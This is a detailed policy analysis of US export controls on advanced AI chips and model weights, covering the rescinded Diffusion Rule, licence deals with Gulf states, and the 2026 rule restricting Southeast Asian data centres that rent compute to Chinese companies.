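Companies based in partner countries could apply for "universal" status, which covered their data centres everywhere outside the embargoed group. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in partner countries and no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of one million H100s could therefore place up to 500,000 abroad, including at most 250,000 outside the partner countries and at most 70,000 in India.

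Companies based outside the embargoed group could apply for "national" status, which covered one country at a time. Each company had its own limit in each country, which rose every quarter until 2027. BIS set the limits at about the size of cluster that leading developers would have needed a year earlier to train their best models. For companies from the middle group, approval also depended on an agreement between their government and the United States.

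| Limit | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, one buyer, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| National cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| National cap with full increase for assurances | 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| One "national" operator in one country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One "national" operator in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

Chips bought by an approved "national" operator did not count towards the country's cap. By 2027 a single such operator in Poland could therefore have owned more than six times as many chips as all the unapproved buyers there could import under licence.

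An approved operator had to meet FedRAMP High, the security standard for cloud systems that hold the US government's most sensitive unclassified data, and have an accredited auditor confirm this every year. Rooms containing the main servers could not have windows. The site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The operator had to account to BIS twice a year for its chips at each facility and report any theft or tampering in transit within 30 days. It could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of an embargoed country.

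Operators also had to keep their chips from supporting censorship or unlawful surveillance. BIS could withdraw an operator's status if it broke the rules.

### The control on model weights

Limiting chips makes it harder for a rival to train an advanced model, but a rival could also steal a model's weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security considered such theft a greater danger than chip smuggling, because a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly. Whoever holds the weights can also remove the model's safeguards. The rule therefore required a licence to export the weights of a closed model (one whose developer has not published them) if its training had used at least 10²⁶ computational operations.

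BIS would apply a presumption of denial to licence applications for exporting model weights outside the partner group. Companies based in partner countries were exempt if they met the security conditions, and could keep weights at their own facilities anywhere outside the embargoed countries. A new version of the foreign direct product rule extended the control to models that foreign companies trained abroad on American-controlled chips. The control did not affect customers who used a model over the internet, because they never received the weights. A company in Mumbai, for example, could still pay for access to the best American models.

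BIS used training computation as a stand-in for a model's capability because research had found that models trained with more computation generally perform better. If a training run achieved 40% of the H100's top 16-bit speed, a cluster at the smaller chip limit of 1,700 H100s would take almost five years to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, while one at the country cap of 50,000 would take about two months. A middle-group country that put its entire cap into one cluster could therefore have trained a model above the threshold. BIS was relying on the frontier having moved well past 10²⁶ operations by then, and on a separate condition that barred approved operators from training such models outside partner countries without permission.

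More fundamentally, the threshold was a fixed number of operations, and developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, so models below the threshold become more capable each year. BIS acknowledged that better measures might appear and said it would consider them.

The rule exempted open weights, which developers publish for anyone to download. BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also concluded that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, because independent researchers use them to study safety and small companies use them to build products such as translation software. A developer could add some training to an open model without bringing it under the control.

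BIS also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since nobody would have reason to steal them. Each stronger open model, including any from China, would therefore have freed some closed models from the control. This was sensible, but it meant that the control would have protected American weights only while they were more capable than the best open model.

### The case for grading the world

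BIS had two main aims. The first was for developers to train the most advanced models in the United States and a few allied countries, where it thought theft and diversion were least likely. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the related goal of keeping most AI data centres in those countries. The second was to delay the wider spread of the largest clusters and newest weights, which BIS argued would give governments time to understand the risks of each generation of models.

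The rule's other aim was to improve security by making it a condition of access to chips. A company that wanted 100,000 processors in Warsaw or Mumbai would have to guard them to American standards, and its government would have to cooperate with Washington. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* describes the intended result as a "U.S.-structured AI ecosystem".

A worldwide licence requirement also addressed Chinese companies' purchases of controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries in countries where sales needed no licence. If the United States added those countries to its list one by one, buyers could move to others not yet listed. Covering every country at once prevented this, but it meant regulating a great many honest buyers.

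### Objections and replies

Nvidia called the rule "misguided" on the day it came out, and argued that it would weaken American competitiveness and do little for security. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned in February 2025 that customers in the middle group would turn to China if they could not count on American supplies. But some AI companies publicly supported the rule, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Anthropic was one of them, and wanted BIS to lower the limit on small orders to make smuggling harder.

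The warning about China was weak for the years the caps covered. Huawei had few if any AI chips to spare for a buyer in India or Brazil, according to the estimate Jeffrey Kessler gave Congress in 2025. The warning was stronger for later years, because BIS set no caps beyond 2027. A company planning a data centre to run into the 2030s could not know how many American chips it could add, which gave it a reason to look for other suppliers.

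The European Union objected to the division of its members, 10 of which were partners and 17 of which were in the middle group. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland, a NATO member that hosts thousands of American troops, also protested. Goods normally cross the German-Polish border without customs checks, so a separate cap for Poland would have been hard to enforce.

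Defenders could answer the charge that the rule denied AI to middle-group countries by noting that people there could use American models online, smaller companies could buy chips without a licence, and larger ones could seek approval as operators. But this doesn't answer the complaint about status, which the Trump administration later adopted. The Commerce Department said the rule had harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", Kharon reports.

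The uniform cap is the hardest part to defend. It did not vary with a country's size or the risk of diversion there, so it was generous for Malta and very tight for India. Because BIS never enforced the rule, nobody knows how many governments would have offered assurances in exchange for more chips.

### Eighteen months without enforcement

In early May 2025 the Commerce Department called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one, according to Jenner & Block. On 13 May it announced that it would rescind the rule, saying the requirements "would have stifled American innovation" (Star Tribune, *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*). Donald Trump was visiting the Middle East that week, while American executives sought AI deals there, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025).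 The caps would have hindered the very large chip sales his administration was negotiating with the Gulf states.

On the same day, BIS issued guidance that focused on China. It warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate American rules, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains. It also warned data centres about training models for Chinese companies if the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

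The simpler rule took much longer than expected. A draft that reached other government departments in February 2026 graded buyers by cluster size instead of by country, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have received quick approval. Buyers planning medium-sized clusters would have had to accept American inspections. An organisation that wanted 200,000 or more chips in one country would have had to get assurances from its government and invest in AI infrastructure in the United States. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March.

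The Diffusion Rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-2026 (Miller & Chevalier, 2026). Companies had to decide for themselves how much weight to give a regulation that officials had promised not to enforce.

In practice, only the older licence requirements applied, which covered about 40 countries and Chinese-owned companies anywhere. A company in India, Malaysia or Poland could buy any number of H100s without having to guard them to American standards, provided it had no parent in an embargoed country. Developers could keep the weights of closed models abroad without meeting the rule's security conditions. Gulf buyers still needed licences, but the US government could now negotiate the quantities with each government.

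The gap also left more room for Chinese companies to rent American chips abroad. Under the Diffusion Rule, buyers using the partner exemption had to promise not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model above the threshold, and approved operators accepted a similar ban. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that without those conditions, the law on such rentals was unsettled. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not in itself an export.

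### What the repeal kept

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed the country groups and their caps, the control on model weights and the exception for small orders. It also ended both classes of approved data-centre operator and a data-centre programme that BIS had started in October 2024, before the Diffusion Rule. It replaced these with licence requirements for five more countries and for data centres that serve Chinese customers.

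BIS kept the older, general programme for validated end users. It also kept an exception that lets companies outside the embargoed group receive AI chips to develop, build or store chips and servers (National Law Review, 2026). Taiwanese server makers, for example, can keep assembling products for customers outside the embargoed countries without a licence for each delivery of chips, provided they don't use the chips to train AI.

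The most important part of the Diffusion Rule still in force is its extension of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips to every destination. Morrison Foerster call the decision to keep that extension a major development. Before January 2025, the foreign direct product rule did not cover an H100 that TSMC sent from Taiwan to a German company for its own use in Frankfurt. The German company still needs no licence, but American law now covers its chip. If the company later rents out enough computing power to Chinese customers, BIS can require a licence for that use, even though the chip has never been in the United States.

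## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: access by agreement

After the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia still needed the chip licences that the United States had required since 2023. Both negotiated directly with Washington for these licences, offering investment in the United States, security measures and looser ties with China. The UAE has since obtained a list of buyers that need no licence, while Saudi Arabia still depends on individual approvals.

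### G42's Chinese ties

BIS extended the chip controls to the Gulf in October 2023 because it had seen Chinese organisations using third countries to get restricted items, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). Gulf buyers formally had a presumption of approval, but officials held up large orders.

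American officials worried most about G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42 used Huawei equipment, had worked with the Chinese genetics company BGI on Covid testing, and held shares in TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that US intelligence agencies feared G42 could pass American technology to China. In January 2024 the chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List.

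By then G42 had begun to align itself with the United States instead of China. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both countries. G42's investment fund sold its Chinese shares soon afterwards. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies also signed a binding security agreement that they had negotiated with the US and UAE governments. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its operations and run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud.

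American suspicion persisted despite this. Cerebras, a US chip designer with close financial ties to G42, had to postpone its stock market listing while it satisfied regulators about those ties, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов*.

### The May 2025 agreements

Donald Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025 and announced a planned 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. If each advanced chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the finished campus could run about 2.5 million of them. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate a 1-gigawatt part of the campus called Stargate UAE, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026.

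Reuters reported a draft agreement under which the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year until at least 2027. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies operating in the UAE would get the rest. The UAE also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. This was part of a wider pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years.

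Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company called Humain during the same trip. Nvidia said it would supply Humain with several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000, and AMD agreed to supply enough chips for another 500 megawatts of data centres. The Saudi company DataVolt planned to invest $20 billion in American data centres and energy projects.

None of these announcements was an export licence, so the sellers still had to wait for BIS.

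### Licences and construction

| Approved | Recipient | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Microsoft, for its UAE data centres | Equivalent of 60,400 Nvidia A100s |
| November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s or equivalent |
| November 2025 | Humain | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s or equivalent |
| November 2026 | Data centres in Qatar | 300,000 advanced chips |

G42's licence covered about a third of what the draft agreement would have given it each year, but was still well above the Diffusion Rule's three-year national cap of 49,900 H100s. A GB300 processor does 16-bit arithmetic roughly two and a half times as fast as an H100, so the 35,000 allowed under the licence equal about 88,000 H100s.

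Both companies wanted more chips. Talal Al Kaissi, who negotiated for G42 in Washington, said the campus was "going to require a lot more", according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025).

The Commerce Department made the G42 and Humain licences conditional on strict security and reporting. In the UAE, the chips had to be placed under a set of safeguards that officials call a Regulated Technology Environment, which the Emirati and American governments oversee together. Public accounts describe these safeguards only in general terms, so they are hard to compare with the guard patrols and yearly audits that the Diffusion Rule specified.

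The chips took another six months to arrive. Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026) reports that the UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced the first delivery on 8 May 2026 and said the campus's first 200 megawatts would open "very soon". In late October, EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) still described Stargate UAE as under construction.

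Emirati companies have also been building in the United States. G42's cloud subsidiary, Core42, is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 in Minneapolis. Aleria, a smaller Abu Dhabi company, announced a first deployment of 8,640 Nvidia chips in the United States, with plans for 16,000, alongside 28 racks of newer systems in the UAE (Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's Aleria to deploy sovereign AI* (2026)). Core42's two sites total 80 megawatts, well short of matching even the first phase in Abu Dhabi. However, the UAE can also meet its commitment by financing data centres that others build.

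The approval for Qatar suggests that the US government has become much more willing to allow chip sales. American-owned data centres will get up to 200,000 of the 300,000 chips, and Qatar's state-owned AI company, QAI, will get the rest, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). American operators also get the larger share in the UAE.

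### The list of approved buyers

On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, alongside close American partners. Exports of AI chips to countries in that group normally need no licence, but BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted particular recipients. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out the arrangement.

| Recipient in the UAE | Licence for AI chips |
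|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Not needed |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Not needed |
| G42 and Core42 | Not needed until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund | Needed, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Everyone else, including state-owned companies and government contractors | Needed |

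The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. Other companies can ask to join it, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which normally help review export licences, have no named role.

Law firms' summaries differ on whether the rule of 19 November 2026 covers the UAE. Holland & Knight describe a new licence requirement for the country, with an exception for transactions involving only pre-approved entities. National Law Review and A&O Shearman name only Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries.

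The July rule's binding provisions named the UAE only in the licence requirement for the weaker chips, in paragraph b of code 3A090. For the stronger chips, in paragraph a, BIS relied on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which had not yet been repealed, and said in the July rule's introduction that it would keep enforcing this requirement for the UAE. The November rule abolished the worldwide requirement. Without a separate provision for the UAE, ordinary buyers there could then have imported the stronger chips without a licence but would still have needed one for the weaker chips. The requirement that Holland & Knight describe is therefore new in form but continues the July policy, which is probably why other summaries leave it out.

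Approved buyers must also still follow American rules on how they use the chips. G42, for example, would need permission to rent Chinese companies more computing power than the November rule allows, even though it is on the list.

G42 and Core42 will lose their exemption in April 2027 unless they become "U.S. companies" or BIS approves them again. The rule does not define the phrase. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that it could refer to their headquarters, parent company or shareholders. She expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the exemption without restructuring the companies. The UAE's national security adviser seems very unlikely to hand over control of the country's main AI company to satisfy an American regulation.

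### Whether access keeps China out

Supporters of the sales argue that the Gulf states will build data centres anyway and that American chips keep Huawei out of them. Huawei has tried to sell its AI processors to the UAE, but its chip shortage weakens this argument, as it did the same warning about the Diffusion Rule. EnterpriseAM finds that no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training.

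G42's history is better evidence that bargaining over access can work. The company gave up Chinese suppliers and investments because it wanted American technology and could not count on getting it. Al Otaiba now describes the UAE as "all in on American tech". But the United States won that change while it was still restricting chips, and each large approval leaves it with less to offer for the next concession. The April 2027 deadline preserves some American bargaining power over G42, but none over the UAE's government agencies, whose exemption has no end date.

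The two sides also seem to expect different things from the partnership. Washington hopes that American chips, software and cloud services will keep the Gulf dependent. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington research organisation, told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf is "steadily inching toward AI sovereignty" and gains autonomy over time by building into the American system. The Gulf already has some influence through its investments. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so money from Abu Dhabi partly finances some of the American developers that Washington wants to keep ahead.

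The two governments' leaders also had business with each other outside chips. ServerNews, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Trump disclosed $263 million from selling a stake in the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial. Middle Eastern investors, including some from the UAE, had earlier announced plans to invest $500 million in the company for a 49% share. This doesn't prove that anyone exchanged money for chips, but it makes it harder to see the approvals as purely a judgement about security.

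BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) also cites the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that year, as a reason for the July upgrade. A valuable military partner may still guard chips poorly, and the July rule relies more on general praise for the UAE's export controls than on evidence about its data centres.

### Diversion, surveillance and control

Critics' oldest concern is that chips sold to the Gulf will end up in China. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, replied in 2025 that AI servers are racks weighing about two tons, so an inspector can visit a data centre and count them. This works well for a large campus with a few known operators, but less well for small shipments passing through Dubai, one of the world's busiest trading hubs. An inspector counting racks also cannot see who is using them over the internet. BIS keeps an export control officer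 in the UAE, but checking remote customers depends largely on records that the operators provide.

Another objection is that the Emirati and Saudi governments could use the computing power to watch their own citizens. In 2019 The New York Times reported that American officials considered ToTok, a popular Emirati messaging app, to be a government spying tool. Corporate records showed G42 as the sole shareholder of the company behind the app. ToTok denied spying on users. The Diffusion Rule would have barred approved operators from supporting unlawful surveillance, but the July rule exempts Emirati government agencies from licensing without a comparable condition. BIS therefore no longer has an application to review before those agencies buy more chips.

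The campus would also put substantial computing power under another government's physical control. A full year's supply of 500,000 chips, each equivalent to two and a half H100s, would equal about 7% of the world's AI capacity by Stanford HAI's count. American companies would operate most of it, and US courts could give those companies orders, though the UAE controls the land, the electricity and the police. In a dispute, Washington could withhold new chips, spare parts and software updates, but the installed chips might run for years.

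The Diffusion Rule would have let an American cloud company place at most 7% of its AI computing power in the UAE. The July rule does not limit how much the eight listed companies can install there. Its supporters would argue that American developers are short of electricity at home and that the Gulf has plenty of cheap energy and land. That is a reason to build some data centres abroad, but it does not by itself justify concentrating them within range of Iranian missiles.

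### Data centres in a war

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, strikes hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the UAE, damaging two of the company's data-centre zones there. A zone is one or more data centres with their own power and network connections, so a fire or power cut in one zone should leave the others running. Customers protect themselves by keeping copies of their data in several zones. In September AWS said it could not restore data and resources held only in one of the UAE zones, EnterpriseAM reports.

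Separate power supplies offer little protection against an enemy that can attack several sites at once. Copies of data stored in another country are safer, but some governments and banks require their data to stay within national borders. An AI developer can keep copies of its model weights elsewhere, so a strike need not destroy the model. The chips are harder to replace, and a training run spread over thousands of them stops if a strike destroys enough of the cluster or its power supply.

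Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf states should treat their AI projects as a single regional one. Spreading capacity among them would reduce the damage from any single strike, although Saudi Arabia and Qatar are also within Iran's range. Air defences could protect one large campus better than many scattered sites, but a campus that serves American companies and helps justify the UAE's status as a military partner is also a more attractive target. If OpenAI and Microsoft come to rely on Abu Dhabi for a large share of their computing power, the United States will have another reason to defend it. Striking Abu Dhabi will also become another way for Iran to hurt the United States without attacking American soil.

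## Southeast Asia: restricting data centres that serve Chinese customers

Gulf buyers have needed American licences for advanced AI chips since 2023. Until 19 November 2026, buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia needed them only if they had a parent company in China or another embargoed country. Data-centre operators in the region bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and rented many of them to Chinese companies that could not legally buy them. Smugglers also sent some chips on to China. The new American rule restricts both smuggling, which was always illegal, and renting, which appeared to be legal.

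### Renting instead of buying

When a Chinese developer rents chips in Malaysia, a local operator imports the servers and runs the building. The developer sends its data and code there, trains a model and transfers the weights back to China without taking possession of the chips.

Mondaq's *Post-Recission* describes a Chinese company whose engineers carried 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysian data centres. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that the company had rented about 300 servers there. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 chips, more than the 2,048 DeepSeek used to train its V3 model.

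As the United States tightened its controls on China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review. Much of the demand came from Chinese customers. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* cites United Nations figures showing that Thailand attracted $9 billion of data-centre investment in the first three quarters of 2025 and Malaysia $4 billion.

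Renting computing capacity seemed legal because American export law covers goods, software and technology. In 2009 BIS advised that a company providing such capacity sends its customer none of the three, so the service falls outside the rules. WilmerHale notes that cloud companies have widely relied on this guidance.

In October 2023 BIS began requiring a licence to send advanced chips to any country if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. It did not say whether this included chips that a Chinese company would only rent. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* pointed out that a set of corrections in 2024 left open whether BIS would add controls on rented computing. Even BIS's May 2025 warning to data centres did not impose a general ban on training models for Chinese companies. A Malaysian operator renting chips to Alibaba for a shopping assistant therefore had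 good reason to think it was obeying the law.

### The Megaspeed case

US officials suspect Alice Huang, the former chief executive of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, of working for Chinese intelligence. Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, which takes the figure from Bloomberg's review of trade records. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) gives a higher figure, an alleged $7.5 billion of chip shipments funnelled to Chinese companies. "Funnelled" could mean renting Alibaba time on chips in Malaysia, which was apparently legal, or sending the chips to China without a licence, which would have been a crime.

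The US government has confirmed an investigation but has not announced charges. According to a joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened the case in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed that June and interviewed Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. DTL's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the statement does not identify the chips or regulations involved.

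The most suggestive public evidence comes from Indonesia, where Ang reports that officials raided a Megaspeed subsidiary and found server racks with no processors. This suggests that nobody installed the chips there, but it doesn't show where they went.

On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. BIS can list a company because of a risk, without proving that it broke the law. Megaspeed says it complies with export controls and that Huang left in August 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Megaspeed has also hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia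 CEO*. Another listed company, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a unit of Alibaba, which denies that it diverted restricted chips.

The listing came 17 months after Nvidia cut Megaspeed off. Chris McGuire, the former White House official who had criticised the H200 approvals, thought the listing was too weak because BIS had left out "footnote 4", which would have covered more chips made abroad. BIS replied that sending Megaspeed advanced AI chips from anywhere was now illegal. BIS appears to be right about those chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that a separate foreign direct product rule already covers them worldwide. McGuire's objection still applies to weaker chips made abroad.

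### Smuggling and its scale

Courts have established more about some smaller cases. In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using shipping documents that misdescribed the goods and hid their destinations. Prosecutors traced more than $50 million of the funding to China.

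*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because successful smugglers leave few records, so Grunewald and Fist had to infer the total from reported cases and market evidence. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington stopped sales of the H20.

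American prosecutions suggest the low end of the range is unlikely. The Department of Justice says it has charged 17 people in six investigations since Trump returned to office, over alleged smuggling worth "billions of dollars". At $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, each billion dollars would buy 33,000 to 40,000 chips. The total would represent fewer chips if it includes complete servers, and officials stopped some of the shipments. But the total covers only the cases that investigators found. If the median estimate is right, smugglers took more chips into China in 2024 than the 80,000 to 96,000 H200s that Nvidia legally sold there in the three months to October 2026.

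### The two licence requirements

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 contains one requirement aimed mainly at smuggling and another aimed at renting.

| | Five-country requirement | Data-centre requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Any country outside the United States |
| What needs a licence | Any delivery of advanced AI chips | Supplying a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in, or owned from, D:5 countries or Macau |
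| Main exemption | Recipients based in, or owned from, the United States | Computing used only for commercial recommender systems |
| Condition of the exemption | Supplier reports to BIS every month | Exporter reports the arrangement to BIS |

A Malaysian telephone company now needs a licence for its first advanced AI chip, even if all its customers are Malaysian, while Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence. But the exemption for American companies covers only the five-country requirement, so Microsoft would still need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP there to Chinese companies.

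According to National Law Review, the rule does not apply to data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent more computing power from a data centre in Virginia than it could rent in Malaysia without a licence. That makes some sense as a security measure, since US authorities can inspect the Virginia data centre and order it to cut off a customer. But it doesn't fit well with BIS's stated aim of keeping the computing power itself from Chinese developers.

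BIS will review licence applications case by case. For the five countries, officials will consider the effect on US security, how well each country enforces its own export controls and whether it cooperates with BIS, according to National Law Review. BIS may also impose penalties, such as import restrictions, on countries whose governments tolerate evasion.

Case-by-case review gives officials wide discretion, and the US government was divided over the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’* cites a New York Times report that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allegedly tried to weaken restrictions on sales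 to China. The report also describes A201, a Malaysian data centre due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars of Nvidia servers, mainly to serve a Chinese technology company. Its operator is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm that Lutnick used to lead and his sons now run. BIS, part of Lutnick's department, would decide whether such a data centre gets a licence.

### Counting to 12 million TPP

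An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the limit works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

A data centre can hold up to 758 Nvidia H100 chips without exceeding the limit. According to National Law Review, three 72-chip racks of Nvidia's newer GB300 systems stay under the limit, but a fourth would exceed it. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, 758 H100s would cost about $19 million to $23 million, so A201 would be far over the limit.

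Under the limit, a Chinese company could still rent enough computing power without a licence to train a model like DeepSeek's V3, a leading Chinese model from 2024. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.79 million hours of processor time on the H800, which has the same processing power as the H100. A cluster of 758 H100s could supply that in about five months. Current frontier models need far more computing power.

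Suppose an operator in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, owns 5,000 H100s. A company based in Beijing rents 400 of them, and the Singapore subsidiary of a company in Shenzhen rents another 400.

800 × 15,824 = 12,659,200

The data centre is over the limit even though each tenant uses only about 6.3 million TPP. WilmerHale explains that BIS adds up all the access that such companies receive, and the subsidiary counts as Chinese because of its parent. The 4,200 chips that serve other customers don't affect the calculation.

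Suppose the operator moves one tenant to a second site in Thailand. If the two sites share workloads and operate as a single system, BIS adds their totals, and the operator is still over the limit. A digital link between the sites is enough, even without a dedicated cable. If they run separately, each provides about 6.3 million TPP and neither reaches the limit. Morrison Foerster suggest that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

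The rule on linked sites makes it hard to avoid the limit when training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Answering users' questions is easier to divide among sites. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten operators and send each question to whichever site had spare capacity. BIS might decide that this makes the sites "linked", but the operators might not know about each other.

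### Customer checks and changes of use

A company selling servers to the Johor operator must obtain the results of the operator's checks on its tenants and be able to show them to BIS. The checks must cover indirect ownership and control as well as the tenant's address, to stop a Chinese company from renting through a nominally independent business it has set up.

Sellers may also have to check who the tenants' customers are. According to Holland & Knight, even a Singaporean tenant's computing power can count towards the limit if the tenant is training a model for a Chinese company or provides AI models to one. Read broadly, this could include an AI service with some Chinese corporate customers. A server seller is unlikely to learn who those customers are unless the tenant tells the operator.

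The requirement can also apply long after delivery. If the Johor operator had only Malaysian tenants when it bought its chips and later rents 800 of them to Chinese companies, it needs a licence for that change, even if another company imported the chips. The seller must warn the operator about this when it sells the chips.

Operators that were already over the limit when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". Losing access to new chips is a serious threat to an operator that expects to replace its chips every few years.

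The recommender exception covers systems that rank or filter products, services or content. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, could rent any number of chips in Malaysia to choose which videos to show, but not to run a chatbot, because the exception excludes systems that generate new content. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reasonably argues that recommender systems do not pose the same security threat, but the same chips can do either job. BIS would have to rely on reports and operators' records to check that a company wasn't using them to train a language model when demand for videos was low.

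### Doubts about BIS's authority

BIS says the data-centre requirement is a "logical extension" of its existing controls. It argues that American regulations count a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a "transfer", which BIS may control. When the Johor operator starts renting to Chinese companies, the use of its chips changes even though they stay in the same racks.

This argument is weaker for operators that have served the same Chinese tenants for years. These operators have neither imported new chips nor changed how they use the old ones, so it is unclear what the 90-day licence would permit. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. It also notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would explicitly allow BIS to control access through cloud services. Congress has not passed the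 bill, and BIS's support for it suggests that officials thought they needed the extra power.

BIS also says that, in past contracts, the 2023 phrase "for an entity" always covered chips that a Chinese company bought indirectly, and any data centre where a Chinese company used more than half the computing power. Under this reading, the data centre's size doesn't matter. If it had 300 H100s and a Chinese tenant used 200, supplying those chips would have required a licence, although 200 H100s are far below the new limit. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

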